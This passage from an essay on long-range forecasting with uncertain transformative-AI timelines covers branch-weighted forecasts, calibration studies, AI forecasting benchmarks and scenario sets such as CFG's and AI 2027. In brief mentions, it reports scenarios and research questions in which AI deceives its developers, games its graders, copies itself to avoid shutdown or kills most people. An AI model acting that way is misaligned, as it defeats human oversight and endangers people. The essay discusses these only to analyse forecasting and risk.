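This formula gives the earlier figure of 22% over 25 years at 1% a year. Adding the yearly risks instead gives 25%, which is close enough for most plans, but at 4% a year adding gives 100% while the formula gives 64%.

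The formula also requires the true yearly risk, which nobody knows. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk of some war is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one war within a century falls from 63% to 51%, because many of the wars in the high-risk case would be second or third wars. Over 25 years the difference is small (21% instead of 22%). This uncertainty gives forecasters a good reason to raise their probabilities a little more slowly than the formula does as the forecast period gets longer.

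Quantities such as national income need a range instead of a single probability. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year on average, and growth in a typical year misses that average by one percentage point. Good years partly cancel bad ones, so the typical error in the size of the economy grows only with the square root of time, to about 5% after 25 years. Now suppose the forecaster is also unsure of the average itself, by half a percentage point. That error repeats every year, so it grows in proportion to time, to 12.5% after 25 years. The combined error is √(5² + 12.5²), or about 13%.

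| Years ahead | Error from yearly noise | Error from doubt about the average | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| 25 | 5% | 12.5% | 13% |
| 50 | 7% | 25% | 26% |

At 2% a year, the economy would be 64% larger after 25 years. Allowing for yearly noise alone, the forecaster would give a range of about 56% to 72%. Adding uncertainty about the average growth rate widens the range to 43% to 88%, and even that should contain the outcome only about two-thirds of the time. A forecaster looking to 2050 should therefore spend nearly all their effort on the average rate, although booms and slumps matter when forecasting next year.

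### A test on 150 years of economic data

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) tested whether simple rules give long-range forecasts with ranges of the right width. They used 136 series on ten variables, with 7 to 18 countries for each variable and most series running from the 1870s to 2020. For each series, they used the first 48 years to forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. They built each range to contain the outcome 68% of the time.

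The next table shows how often the ranges from three of their six rules did so in the median series. Growth, inflation and stock returns tend to move back toward an average, while interest rates, exchange rates and the share of income that countries invest tend to drift.

| Rule | Returning series: 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Wandering series: 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
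| Past average, with every year independent | 50% | 42% | 27% | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| Past average, with departures that fade gradually | 70% | 66% | 54% | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| Latest value plus random steps | 95% | 98% | 100% | 70% | 72% | 78% |

The first rule's ranges were much too narrow because it treats bad years as independent, as in the "yearly noise" column above, while in real economies bad years come in runs. The second rule allows for this, and on the returning series its 25-year ranges were about 1.5 times as wide as the first rule's and contained the outcome almost as often as they should. The third rule's 98% is unimpressive because its ranges were about 14 times as wide as the first rule's. But it was the best of the three for interest rates, so a forecaster has to decide which kind of series they have before choosing a rule.

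Lunsford and West conclude that well-calibrated ranges are possible for 25 years but not for 50. Even the 25-year result rests on little data, because each series has room for at most four separate 25-year periods, and many of the countries went through the same wars and depressions. Still, the ranges held up between 1919 and 2020, which is encouraging because that period included the Great Depression and the Second World War. The 25-year ranges are a reasonable starting point for forecasting 2050, now 24 years away, in a future without transformative AI.

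### Weighting by arrival date

To bring AI in, the forecaster divides the future into periods in which transformative AI might arrive. The periods must not overlap, and together they must cover every case, including the one in which it never arrives. The probability of any claim X is then:

P(X) = the sum, over all periods, of P(arrival in that period) × P(X given arrival in that period)

One example is the claim that in 2050 more than 55% of Americans aged 16 and over will have a job or be looking for one, compared with 62% now. The figures below are invented, though the first two weights are close to the pooled estimates for the expert panel's milestone.

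| Transformative AI arrives | Chance | Chance that the claim is true if so | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 2031–2040 | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| 2041–2050 | 15% | 65% | 10% |
| After 2050 or never | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Total | 100% | | 59% |

A forecaster who only extended the trend would say 80%. One with shorter timelines, who gave the four periods probabilities of 50%, 25%, 10% and 15%, would say 51%.

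The 80% has to be a forecast for a world where transformative AI does not arrive by 2050. If the forecaster has already lowered it because of AI, the formula counts AI twice. The opposite mistake is to leave AI out of a forecast and then present it as an overall forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked an AI forecasting system for the chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. It answered 7% and described this as an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

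It is unclear whether the first system's forecast left out fast AI progress or included it but gave it little weight. This could change the forecast substantially. For example, if 7% applies only without transformative AI, and there is a 40% chance that such AI arrives in time and raises the probability to 30%, the overall forecast is 0.6 × 7% + 0.4 × 30%, or about 16%.

### Which input matters most

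Moving ten points of weight from the last period to the first changes the total by 0.10 × (80% − 40%), or four points. The arrival date therefore affects the total only to the extent that the early and late branches differ. The next table repeats the jobs calculation with smaller and larger effects of AI. The figures in brackets are the chances that the claim is true in each of the four periods.

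| Assumed effect of AI on work | Longer timeline (25, 30, 15, 30) | Shorter timeline (50, 25, 10, 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Small (70%, 75%, 80%, 80%) | 76% | 74% |
| Medium (40%, 50%, 65%, 80%) | 59% | 51% |
| Large (10%, 20%, 50%, 80%) | 40% | 27% |

Doubling the chance of arrival by 2030 changes the middle row by eight points, while changing the assumed effect on employment changes the first column by 36 points. For this claim, people would learn more by debating how transformative AI would affect employment than by continuing the extensive debate about when it will arrive.

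In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. Respondents gave an overall forecast and then separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about the effects of highly capable AI, and much less because they disagreed about when it would arrive.

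The median economist forecast growth of 2.5% a year overall and 3.5% if AI progress is rapid. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, says that the extra percentage point would make the economy 25% larger in 2050, and that economists gave the rapid case a 14% chance on average. In the rapid case, they expected 55% of people to be working or looking for work in 2050, which would give the claim in the example about even odds. Their ranges were also appropriately wider in that case.

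We can check these answers for consistency, because an overall forecast should equal the average of the forecasts for each scenario, weighted by probability. If rapid AI progress has a 14% chance and would bring 3.5% growth, and the overall forecast is 2.5%, growth in the other scenarios must average about 2.3%. That is well above the 1.7% in typical official and private long-run forecasts, so the economists seem to expect AI to raise growth somewhat even if progress isn't rapid. The check is rough because it mixes averages with medians.

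Nobody can yet test the figures for the rapid case. One earlier estimate that Karger and colleagues review gives about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. A planner who uses only the 3.5% forecast for the rapid case is ignoring an unresolved disagreement.

### What early AI would barely change

The number of adults at the end of 2035 can be forecast safely, because all of them had been born by the end of 2017. If transformative AI arrived in 2030, it would have five years to change death rates or migration, and it could not change the total by much short of a catastrophe. Most of the houses, roads and sewers that people will use in 2035 also exist already.

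Accountants' pay, the price of legal advice and the size of the economy in 2050 are at the other extreme, because they depend on how scarce skilled human work is, and transformative AI would change that. In the branches where it arrives early, the past trend in accountants' pay has almost no known connection with their pay in 2050, so an honest forecast would be a very wide range.

Religion and national borders are somewhere in between. They change slowly, and AI could push them either way. A forecaster who can't tell which way should move the early-branch probability towards what they would have estimated without the trend, instead of inventing a dramatic effect. A quick test is to forecast the claim twice, once assuming transformative AI arrives in 2030 and once assuming it never arrives. If the two probabilities are within a few percentage points, the forecaster can leave AI timelines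 out of that forecast.

### Are forecasts for 2050 still worth making?

The chance of early AI leaves the single combined forecast for the jobs claim with very little information, though it does not make all long-range forecasting pointless. A well-calibrated forecast of 59% has an expected Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from saying 50% about everything. A well-calibrated forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.16.

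The separate branches give planners more information than the combined forecast does. In the example, there is a 45% chance that transformative AI does not arrive before 2041. In that case, people who had stopped making ordinary forecasts would have spent 15 years planning pensions and schools without them. The branches are also easy to update. If 2030 passes without transformative AI, the other three weights scale up to 40%, 20% and 40%, and the combined forecast rises to 65% without any new analysis of jobs.

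A more serious problem is that one unknown now affects nearly every forecast for 2050. Of a hundred claims that have the same probabilities as the jobs claim and are linked only by AI, about 40 will come true if transformative AI arrives by 2030, and about 80 if it doesn't arrive by 2050. A forecaster who gave each claim 59% would look badly calibrated in both cases, even if every number in the table had been right.

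Learning the arrival date would remove only about 8% of the uncertainty about any one of the hundred claims, as measured by the logarithmic score. But it would remove about 90% of the variance in how many of them come true, because the other surprises mostly cancel out. By the usual formula for correlated claims, the hundred are equivalent to about nine independent ones. Real claims would not all move in the same direction, but their errors would still be linked.

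### Scoring each branch separately

Forecasters can reduce this problem by publishing the branches as well as the total. Graders then score only the branch that happened and cancel the others, much as a prediction market refunds bets when the condition for them isn't met. They score the arrival weights separately, which shows whether a forecaster was wrong about when AI would arrive or about what it would do.

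The logarithmic score can be split in this way. If transformative AI arrives in 2035 and the jobs claim comes true, the forecaster in the example scores −ln 0.30 for the date and −ln 0.50 for the claim. These add up to 1.90, the same score as for giving both events together a 15% chance.

A forecast that depends on whether transformative AI has arrived has to state that condition in writing from the start. Otherwise, the forecaster can take credit if the trend holds and, if it fails, say that the forecast never applied to a world with such advanced AI. The test for arrival must also exclude the outcome being forecast, as a capability milestone does. If graders decide that AI is transformative because employment has collapsed, a forecast of employment after its arrival is partly true by definition.

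Even with good rules, most branches will never be scored, because only one of them will happen. A person may understand very well what transformative AI would do by 2050 if it arrived in 2029, but be unable to prove it because AI did not arrive that year.

### Conditional and causal claims

In the table, the jobs claim has a 40% chance if transformative AI arrives by 2030 and an 80% chance if it doesn't arrive by 2050. As with the earlier forecasts about populists and the EU, early AI might not cause the whole 40-point difference, because futures with early AI probably also have heavy investment, plentiful chips and few regulations, and some of these could affect jobs by themselves.

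Whether this matters depends on who is using the forecast. A pension fund can't change when AI arrives, so it needs only the conditional forecast. A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs a causal forecast, because it has to know what the delay itself would change. The 40-point gap may be larger than the benefit of waiting.

### Looking for near-term questions about AI risk

Conditional forecasts can also connect distant outcomes with nearer events. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would most change people's views about catastrophe by 2100. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 reading, writing and talking on video calls. The worried group's median chance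 of an existential catastrophe from AI fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The answer to a useful question must be able to change people's minds and have a fair chance of surprising them. The Institute gives the example of a worried participant who starts with a 25% estimate of catastrophe and names an event that has a 20% chance of happening. If the event happens, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if not, it rises to 29.7%. The weighted average of the two is still 25%, as it has to be. By the Institute's measure, this question is only around 5–10% as informative as being told outright whether the catastrophe will occur.

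One of the best questions for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap between a worried person and a sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Near-term questions did so little to settle the dispute because the groups agreed about much of what would come first. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Questions about economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities are often discussed, but they were not much help in resolving this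 disagreement.

To find better questions for its *Conditional Trees* study, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, then wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. Eight superforecasters estimated how the answer to each question would change their estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The public can forecast four of the study's questions on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

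The ninefold difference is still small in absolute terms. The best question in the comparison scored 6.3% of the maximum, and the best popular question scored 0.28%. The top question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response, so a "yes" would come rather late to serve as a warning. All these scores also depend on people predicting how they would change their own minds, and nobody knows how well they can do that.

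The experts thought extinction much more likely if there was a "warning shot", such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. This surprised a reader of the study, who expected a warning shot to frighten governments into acting, and so perhaps to lower the risk. A warning shot could lower the risk and still be evidence that the risk is high. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that advanced AI is hard to control, and that a warning shot has a 40% chance of happening if it is and a 5% chance if it isn't. Seeing one makes people careful, which cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 15% if AI is hard to control and from 1% to 0.5% if it isn't.

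The risk after a warning shot is then about 12%, compared with 5% if none occurs. A warning shot lowers the risk whether or not AI is hard to control, but it is also evidence that AI is hard to control. It raises the probability of that from 30% to 77%. Keeping small AI accidents from the public because 12% is higher than 5% would therefore increase the risk.

### What AI forecasters can do

Working out dozens of branches by hand is slow, but AI forecasters could do it quickly and cheaply. They are mostly ordinary language models inside a program that makes them search for evidence and combine several estimates. The forecast about colds took five minutes, drew on 212 sources and cost $8.

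The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on standard questions. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's test, according to its report *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points.

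Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the Institute's result. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that the human scores date from 2024 and come from people working largely alone, although teams do better. It also suspects that some systems copy prediction-market prices. The first complaint is fair, and the Institute admits that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. But the professionals in Wilson's contest, who were forecasting in 2026, were barely ahead.

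These contests use short-range questions with no conditions attached. On conditional questions, Alexander reports that the Institute found AI systems significantly worse about a year ago, and experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The experts also suggested that AI could approximate a causal forecast by making many conditional ones, each holding other circumstances fixed. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but manageable for a machine. At least one company tries something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The forecaster would also have to choose the right circumstances, because holding fixed something that the policy changes would hide part of the policy's effect.

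Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise in the real world, so researchers at the Institute use Freeciv, a free strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations trade, build and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused eight games at turn 60 and played each one onward 1,000 times to measure how likely each outcome was. They asked 24 language models for forecasts, told them one fact about what happened later, and asked again. When the fact mattered, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that, on average, revising did not improve their forecasts. No model did better than a base rate calculated from other games without using the new fact.

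Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found much the same with a causal test in *CivWorldBench*. They saved a game, changed one thing, such as a civilisation's treasury, and compared what followed with an unchanged copy. Most of the 11 models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but nine scored far worse on its size than a forecaster who always predicted no effect. The models moved their forecasts about as much for dummy changes, which should have made little or no difference, as for real ones. A model given a manual on the game's rules did slightly better than predicting no effect, so the task is hard but possible.

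The models did better in a disease simulator, where Lee and colleagues asked how many people would catch an infection if part of the population were vaccinated. All 23 models tested there beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Epidemics follow well-known equations. Nobody has such equations for a society with transformative AI, so Freeciv is probably the closer comparison. Lee and colleagues also kept the models' reasoning time short where they could, and a system with more time might do better.

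Fast growth causes a different problem. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models the early part of series whose growth accelerates and may then break, such as epidemics, house-price bubbles and hyperinflation. When forecasting far ahead, the more capable models gave worse ranges because they extended the growth further upwards. One forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. Scores on simple yes-or-no questions did not reveal the problem.

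Lee and colleagues found the opposite error in Freeciv and in the same measles records that Merrill and colleagues used. Outcomes exceeded the models' upper estimates far too often. Both findings can be true if the models' forecasts are usually a little too low and occasionally much too high, since a few enormous errors can dominate an average. Either way, the models' ranges are unreliable for the kind of series that matters most if AI begins to speed up its own development.

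For now, a planner can reasonably use AI forecasters to draft the branches, collect base rates and suggest which way each outcome would move. The planner should estimate the size of each movement from historical cases, where there are any, and test the decision against effects half and twice as large.

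## Building scenarios for very different futures

To decide what to do, a planner who knows the chance of transformative AI by 2030 also has to work out who might lose their jobs, which taxes would stop coming in and what a government could still change by then. Scenarios help with this, but there are millions of possible ones, and people who imagine a future in detail tend to start believing in it.

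### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn, co-author of *The Year 2000*, began writing scenarios in the 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so he had no past cases to study. He wrote imaginary wars step by step, with each side responding to the other's last move, to find decisions that officers had not thought about. The word "scenario" came from the film business, where it meant the outline of a plot.

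Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, adapted the method for business around 1970. In two 1985 articles for *Harvard Business Review*, he recalled that his team's first scenarios only combined obvious uncertainties, and managers could do little with them. He then began to separate what was already settled from what was still open. He gave the example of the Ganges, where heavy monsoon rain in the mountains means that high water will reach the cities downstream within days. His team applied the same reasoning to oil. The world needed more oil from the exporting countries every year, but some of them already earned more than they could spend, so they had little reason to keep raising output. In 1972 the team warned managers of a possible price shock. Arab producers cut their exports in October 1973, and the price roughly quadrupled within months.

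Shell's experience is the best-known success of scenario planning, but it is weak evidence for the method. It is a single case, known mostly from Wack's own account, and nobody knows how Shell would have done without the scenarios. Wack admitted that at first the scenarios interested managers more than they changed what managers did. The part that succeeded was also close to a forecast, because Wack thought the settled facts made some kind of shock very likely.

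### From one decision to several worlds

Suppose a city must decide in 2027 whether to build a university campus with 8,000 places, which would have to stay fairly full until 2060 to repay its debts. Stating this decision before building scenarios shortens the work, because the planners can ignore any uncertainty that would not change it.

The planners then list the uncertainties that could change it. Past births have mostly settled the number of local 18-year-olds until 2044, so it should be nearly the same in every scenario. They don't know whether employers will still pay more for graduates, whether foreign students will come, whether AI tutors will replace lectures, or whether the government will keep subsidising fees. They choose the few uncertainties that matter most and discard combinations of outcomes that make no sense, such as a collapse in office work by 2032 along with record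 demand for accounting degrees.

Each remaining scenario needs dates and institutions. "AI transforms education" is too vague to test a plan against. In a more useful version, the city's two largest employers stop hiring graduates in 2031. A new government cuts loans for courses with poor job prospects in 2032, and applications fall by 40% in 2033, when the campus is half built. Meanwhile, the number of people over 80 keeps rising, and the hospitals are short of nurses. With these details, the planners have to ask whether a lecture hall can become a nursing school, a question they might have missed with the vague version.

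Finally, they test each plan in each world and record where it fails, how soon they would notice, and what they could still change. A campus built all at once would leave this city with debts and empty rooms, but if the city built it in two stages, it could stop after the first. If a plan does well in every world, the worlds may be too similar.

### Ten million combinations

Ten factors with five possible values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Nobody can read that many, so analysts check whether values can occur together, two at a time. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values. That makes 1,125 judgements, which a small team can make in a few days. Ruling out one pair of values, such as "office work collapses" and "record demand for accountants", removes 390,625 combinations.

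The number of combinations left depends heavily on how strict the team is. Ruling out a random 10% of the pairs of values leaves about 85,000 combinations on average, while ruling out 20% leaves only about 430. Two careful teams could therefore start from the same factors and end up with very different sets of worlds.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, used this method for a set of AI scenarios published in 2025. CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine, each of which either happens or doesn't. One is whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, and another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree to binding limits on powerful models. Together, the nine factors have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations.

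CFG describes four rules for discarding combinations, which together would reduce the 512 to 210. It then cut these to about ten by grouping similar stories and dropping variations that would not affect a policymaker's decision. Much of the selection therefore depended on judgement about what policymakers needed, and even the rules were not purely logical. For example, CFG left out worlds in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It did this to concentrate on the dangers, though it acknowledges that such worlds are not unlikely. A minister who used the set to decide whether to restrict these models would see their possible harms more clearly than their benefits.

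Another rule may have removed a world by mistake. Unless there is an international agreement, CFG rules out worlds where one developer is a year ahead of all others and the American lead over China is under a year. But both could be true if the leading developer were Chinese.

### Four sets of AI scenarios

CFG's *The future of AI* arranges the results by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced AI. It has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings.

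Plateau is the scenario in which progress slows, as companies run short of good data and AI systems learn to trick the programs that grade them. In 2027 the leading company makes a last attempt, using five times as much computing power as any earlier public model. In one ending, the gains are modest, AI shares crash, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary tool. In the other, the attempt succeeds, a rival releases a similar model, and criminals use altered copies for a wave of cyberattacks. So only one of the ten endings describes a lasting stall, and its story stops in 2029, three decades before the city's campus has to pay for itself.

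Ordinary events continue in Plateau. The US and China fight a trade war, America probably enters a recession, ageing populations make governments keen on cheap AI for health care, and a new US president takes office. In the fast worlds, the main conflicts come from AI itself. CFG's team first assumed that an arms race would lead to war, but outside experts persuaded them to add an ending in which the great powers stay hostile without fighting. None of the factors CFG lists is about population, and CFG treats a world recession mainly as a possible threat to AI funding.

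The UK's Government Office for Science used a similar method for five scenarios set in 2030. They vary by AI's capability, its safety, who controls it, how widely people use it, and relations between countries. They leave out population, which is reasonable for scenarios that end in 2030. One scenario, "AI Disappoints", describes a world where AI progress stalls.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) instead wrote a single dated story, meant to be as accurate as possible. They wrote what they thought would happen in the first few months, then continued one period at a time to the end. They threw the story away and started again several times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people.

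In the story, China brings its AI companies together in 2026 and steals the leading American company's best model in February 2027. By September, the American company has an AI that is better at AI research than any human, and evidence emerges that this AI is deceiving its makers. A committee votes on whether to keep using it. In the first ending, the committee keeps using it, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone. In a more hopeful ending, written later, the committee slows down, researchers build a safer system, and a small group of executives and officials ends up in control of it.

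Both endings reach superintelligence by the spring of 2028, so neither covers a future in which AI progress stalls. They also share the same events up to October 2027. A plan that works in both could still fail if China never centralises its AI research or if progress takes ten years longer.

Ordinary politics continues in *AI 2027*, but almost all of it is about AI. The vice president campaigns in the 2028 US primaries on having prevented dangerous superintelligence, and Congress sends payments to people who have lost their jobs. Other crises appear mostly in a footnote, where Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the president's top priority in early 2027, ahead of AI, might be a military build-up around Taiwan or a new war in the Middle East.

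In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, which recommends that the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), both countries would agree to a slowdown that each can verify, with several companies in several countries advancing slowly. One reader objected that the scenario assumes politicians will come to see AI much as AI safety researchers do, although American leaders have been thinking about wars and other foreign disputes. The reader also thought that a government this worried would take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out.

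*AI 2040* would be a poor choice for the "slow" world in a set of scenarios. Although superintelligence is postponed for a decade, *AI 2040* projects in a footnote that world output will grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year, while the population hardly grows. The economy would change beyond recognition before the campus had been open for ten years.

| Set | Design | Does it include a stall? | Ordinary politics, population and war |
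|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | Five scenarios, ten endings | Yes, in one ending | Recession, ageing and elections in Plateau; AI rivalry can lead to war in a fast world |
| UK government | Five scenarios for 2030 | Yes, "AI Disappoints" | Relations between countries are a factor; population is not |
| *AI 2027* | One dated story, two endings | No | Elections continue; other wars are barely mentioned; no role for population |
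| *AI 2040* | One recommended path | No, only a deliberate delay | Election campaigns about AI; population nearly constant |

The city could use parts of all four, but it would have to add a stall that lasts until 2060 and the births, recessions and changes of government that would occur in any scenario. The four sets are also not fully independent. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both helped write *AI 2027*, were among the experts who commented on CFG's drafts, and CFG used *AI 2027*'s estimates of available computing power as an upper limit for most of its own.

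### How AI 2027 has fared

AI Futures Project wanted its *AI 2027* scenario to be checked, and has graded it twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%, depending on which measures were included and how they were combined, and used 75% as a working figure. The two grades are not directly comparable, because the project dropped some older predictions before the second.

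In the story, the leading company has an automated coder by January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the story's pace, reaching that point would take 28 months, until August 2027, and at 60% it would take 35 months, until March 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, which is doubtful because each new AI in the story speeds up the research that produces the next one, so a small early delay could grow.

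The pace also leaves out predictions about politics, which did worse. AI Futures Project is pleased with the chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", but considers the next one, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. As far as the group can tell, China has not merged its AI companies or made computing power an overriding priority. The group's largest error on any measure was in predicting how many Americans would name AI as a top problem, since the survey it had chosen showed no increase. It wonders whether it chose the wrong survey, because people do seem to care more about AI than a year ago, but it still counts the error. It also expected the leading company to be better protected against hackers and disloyal staff than Anthropic and OpenAI are. It correctly put China's best models about six months behind America's.

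Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were also better at predicting technology than its effects on society. For the city, getting politics wrong could matter more than being a few months off on coding, because politicians decide how to fund universities.

### Why the likeliest story can be too early

When *AI 2027* was published, 2027 was its authors' modal year for superhuman AI and their medians were somewhat later, according to a note they added in November 2025. Many readers had taken the title to mean that they expected superhuman AI in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines the modal year as the single most likely year, and the median as the date by which there is a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived.

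The next table shows how the two can differ, using invented numbers.

| Arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% | 100% |

The most likely year for the AI milestone is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is a 77% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of 2027. The most likely year is earlier than the median because the milestone could arrive much later than 2027 but not much sooner. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, but that this median had moved later by publication. He also accepts that such a detailed story is unlikely to come true, but thinks it is worth writing.

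Stories built from the most likely next step also leave out too many surprises. Suppose there are twenty possible shocks, such as a war, a pandemic or a financial crisis, and each has an independent 10% chance of happening within three years. The most likely history contains none of them, because each is more likely not to happen. But that history has only a 12% chance of coming true, and the average number of shocks is two. A writer who always picks the most likely next event will therefore produce an unusually calm world, apart from AI. This may be one reason other wars barely appear in *AI 2027*. The city could correct for this by adding one or two randomly chosen ordinary shocks to each of its worlds.

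### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Many scenario planners refuse to attach probabilities to their scenarios. They worry that managers will pick the most likely one and ignore the rest, which would bring back the single forecast that scenarios were supposed to replace. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but chose not to, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead there. A technical objection is that a story as detailed as *AI 2027* has almost no chance of coming true in full, so any accurate probability would be close to zero and of no use to readers.

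When scenarios are published without probabilities, people still assume some, as they have in climate research. In 2001 the climatologist Stephen Schneider complained that the IPCC had published a wide range of emissions scenarios without saying how likely they were, which meant users would have to guess. Nearly twenty years later, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in a *Nature* comment that many researchers and journalists were treating a later scenario with very high emissions as "business as usual", although it had become increasingly unlikely.

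Readers of AI scenarios may judge how likely an outcome is by counting the stories that end in it. Someone who gives CFG's ten endings equal weight will put the chance of a lasting stall at 10%, only because CFG wrote one such ending. If CFG had split the stall into four stories, the same reader would put the chance at 4 in 13, or 31%.

It seems best to assign probabilities to groups of futures, like the arrival periods in the jobs forecast, rather than to single stories. A planner could give a 30% chance to transformative AI by 2032, then write one story to show what such a future might be like. That story may have less than a one-in-a-million chance of coming true, but it is useful if a plan that copes with it would also cope with most other futures in its group.

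### Why imagining a future makes it seem likelier

Planners can overestimate the probabilities of detailed scenarios even when the scenarios are sorted into well-defined groups. Tetlock's experts gave the detailed branches of Canada's future probabilities that added up to 158%. People judge a branch's probability mostly by how easily they can picture it, and a few plausible steps towards a referendum or a recession make it easier to picture. They then raise that branch's probability without lowering the others enough, so the total exceeds 100%.

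The effect isn't limited to politics. In a 1994 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that one group estimated, on average, that 58% of deaths result from natural causes. Another group gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, and these added up to 73%.

Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow (2001) asked experts how likely the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been, at different points, to end in violence. Experts who first considered specific ways this might have happened thought it more likely, even though they all knew the crisis had ended peacefully.

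These results are awkward for scenario planners because the foxes, who forecast best, were the most affected by the Canadian question. The hedgehogs were less affected, mainly because they dismissed stories that did not fit their big idea.

Defenders of scenarios reply that most organisations have the opposite problem, because their managers are nearly certain of one future and have never thought seriously about another. Paul Schoemaker, a scenario consultant and researcher, reported in 1993 that working through scenarios generally led people to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities. This is an improvement if their ranges were too narrow before, as people's ranges usually are. A manager who hasn't thought about transformative AI and gives it a 1% chance of arriving by 2035 may well be closer to the truth after a scenario exercise, even one that makes early arrival seem too likely.

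Both sides can be right, because a scenario exercise probably helps someone who is sure of one future and may harm someone who already takes several seriously. The harm is also easy to limit. The city's planners could write down their probabilities before and after the exercise, making each set add up to 100%. If the chance of early AI has gone from 20% to 45%, someone should have to name the fact or argument that justifies the change. Dividing everything by 1.58 at the end isn't enough, because this would still favour whichever future the team had divided into the most stories.

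### Joining scenarios to forecasting questions

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed that scenario planners and forecasters work together. Scenario planners imagine distant futures but can't tell which one is approaching. Forecasters can give accurate probabilities for events in the next year or two, though they may be asked about things that hardly matter. Scoblic and Tetlock suggest starting with the scenarios and using them to write groups of short-range questions whose answers would differ from one future to another. Forecasters then assign probabilities to the answers, and planners watch how those probabilities change.

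The campus planners might ask whether employers will advertise at least 20% fewer graduate jobs in 2028 than in 2026. They would estimate the chance of this in each group of futures. The figures here are invented.

| Group of futures | Chance now | Chance of a 20% fall | Chance after a fall | Chance if there is no fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early transformative AI | 30% | 60% | 58% | 17% |
| Gradual progress | 40% | 25% | 32% | 43% |
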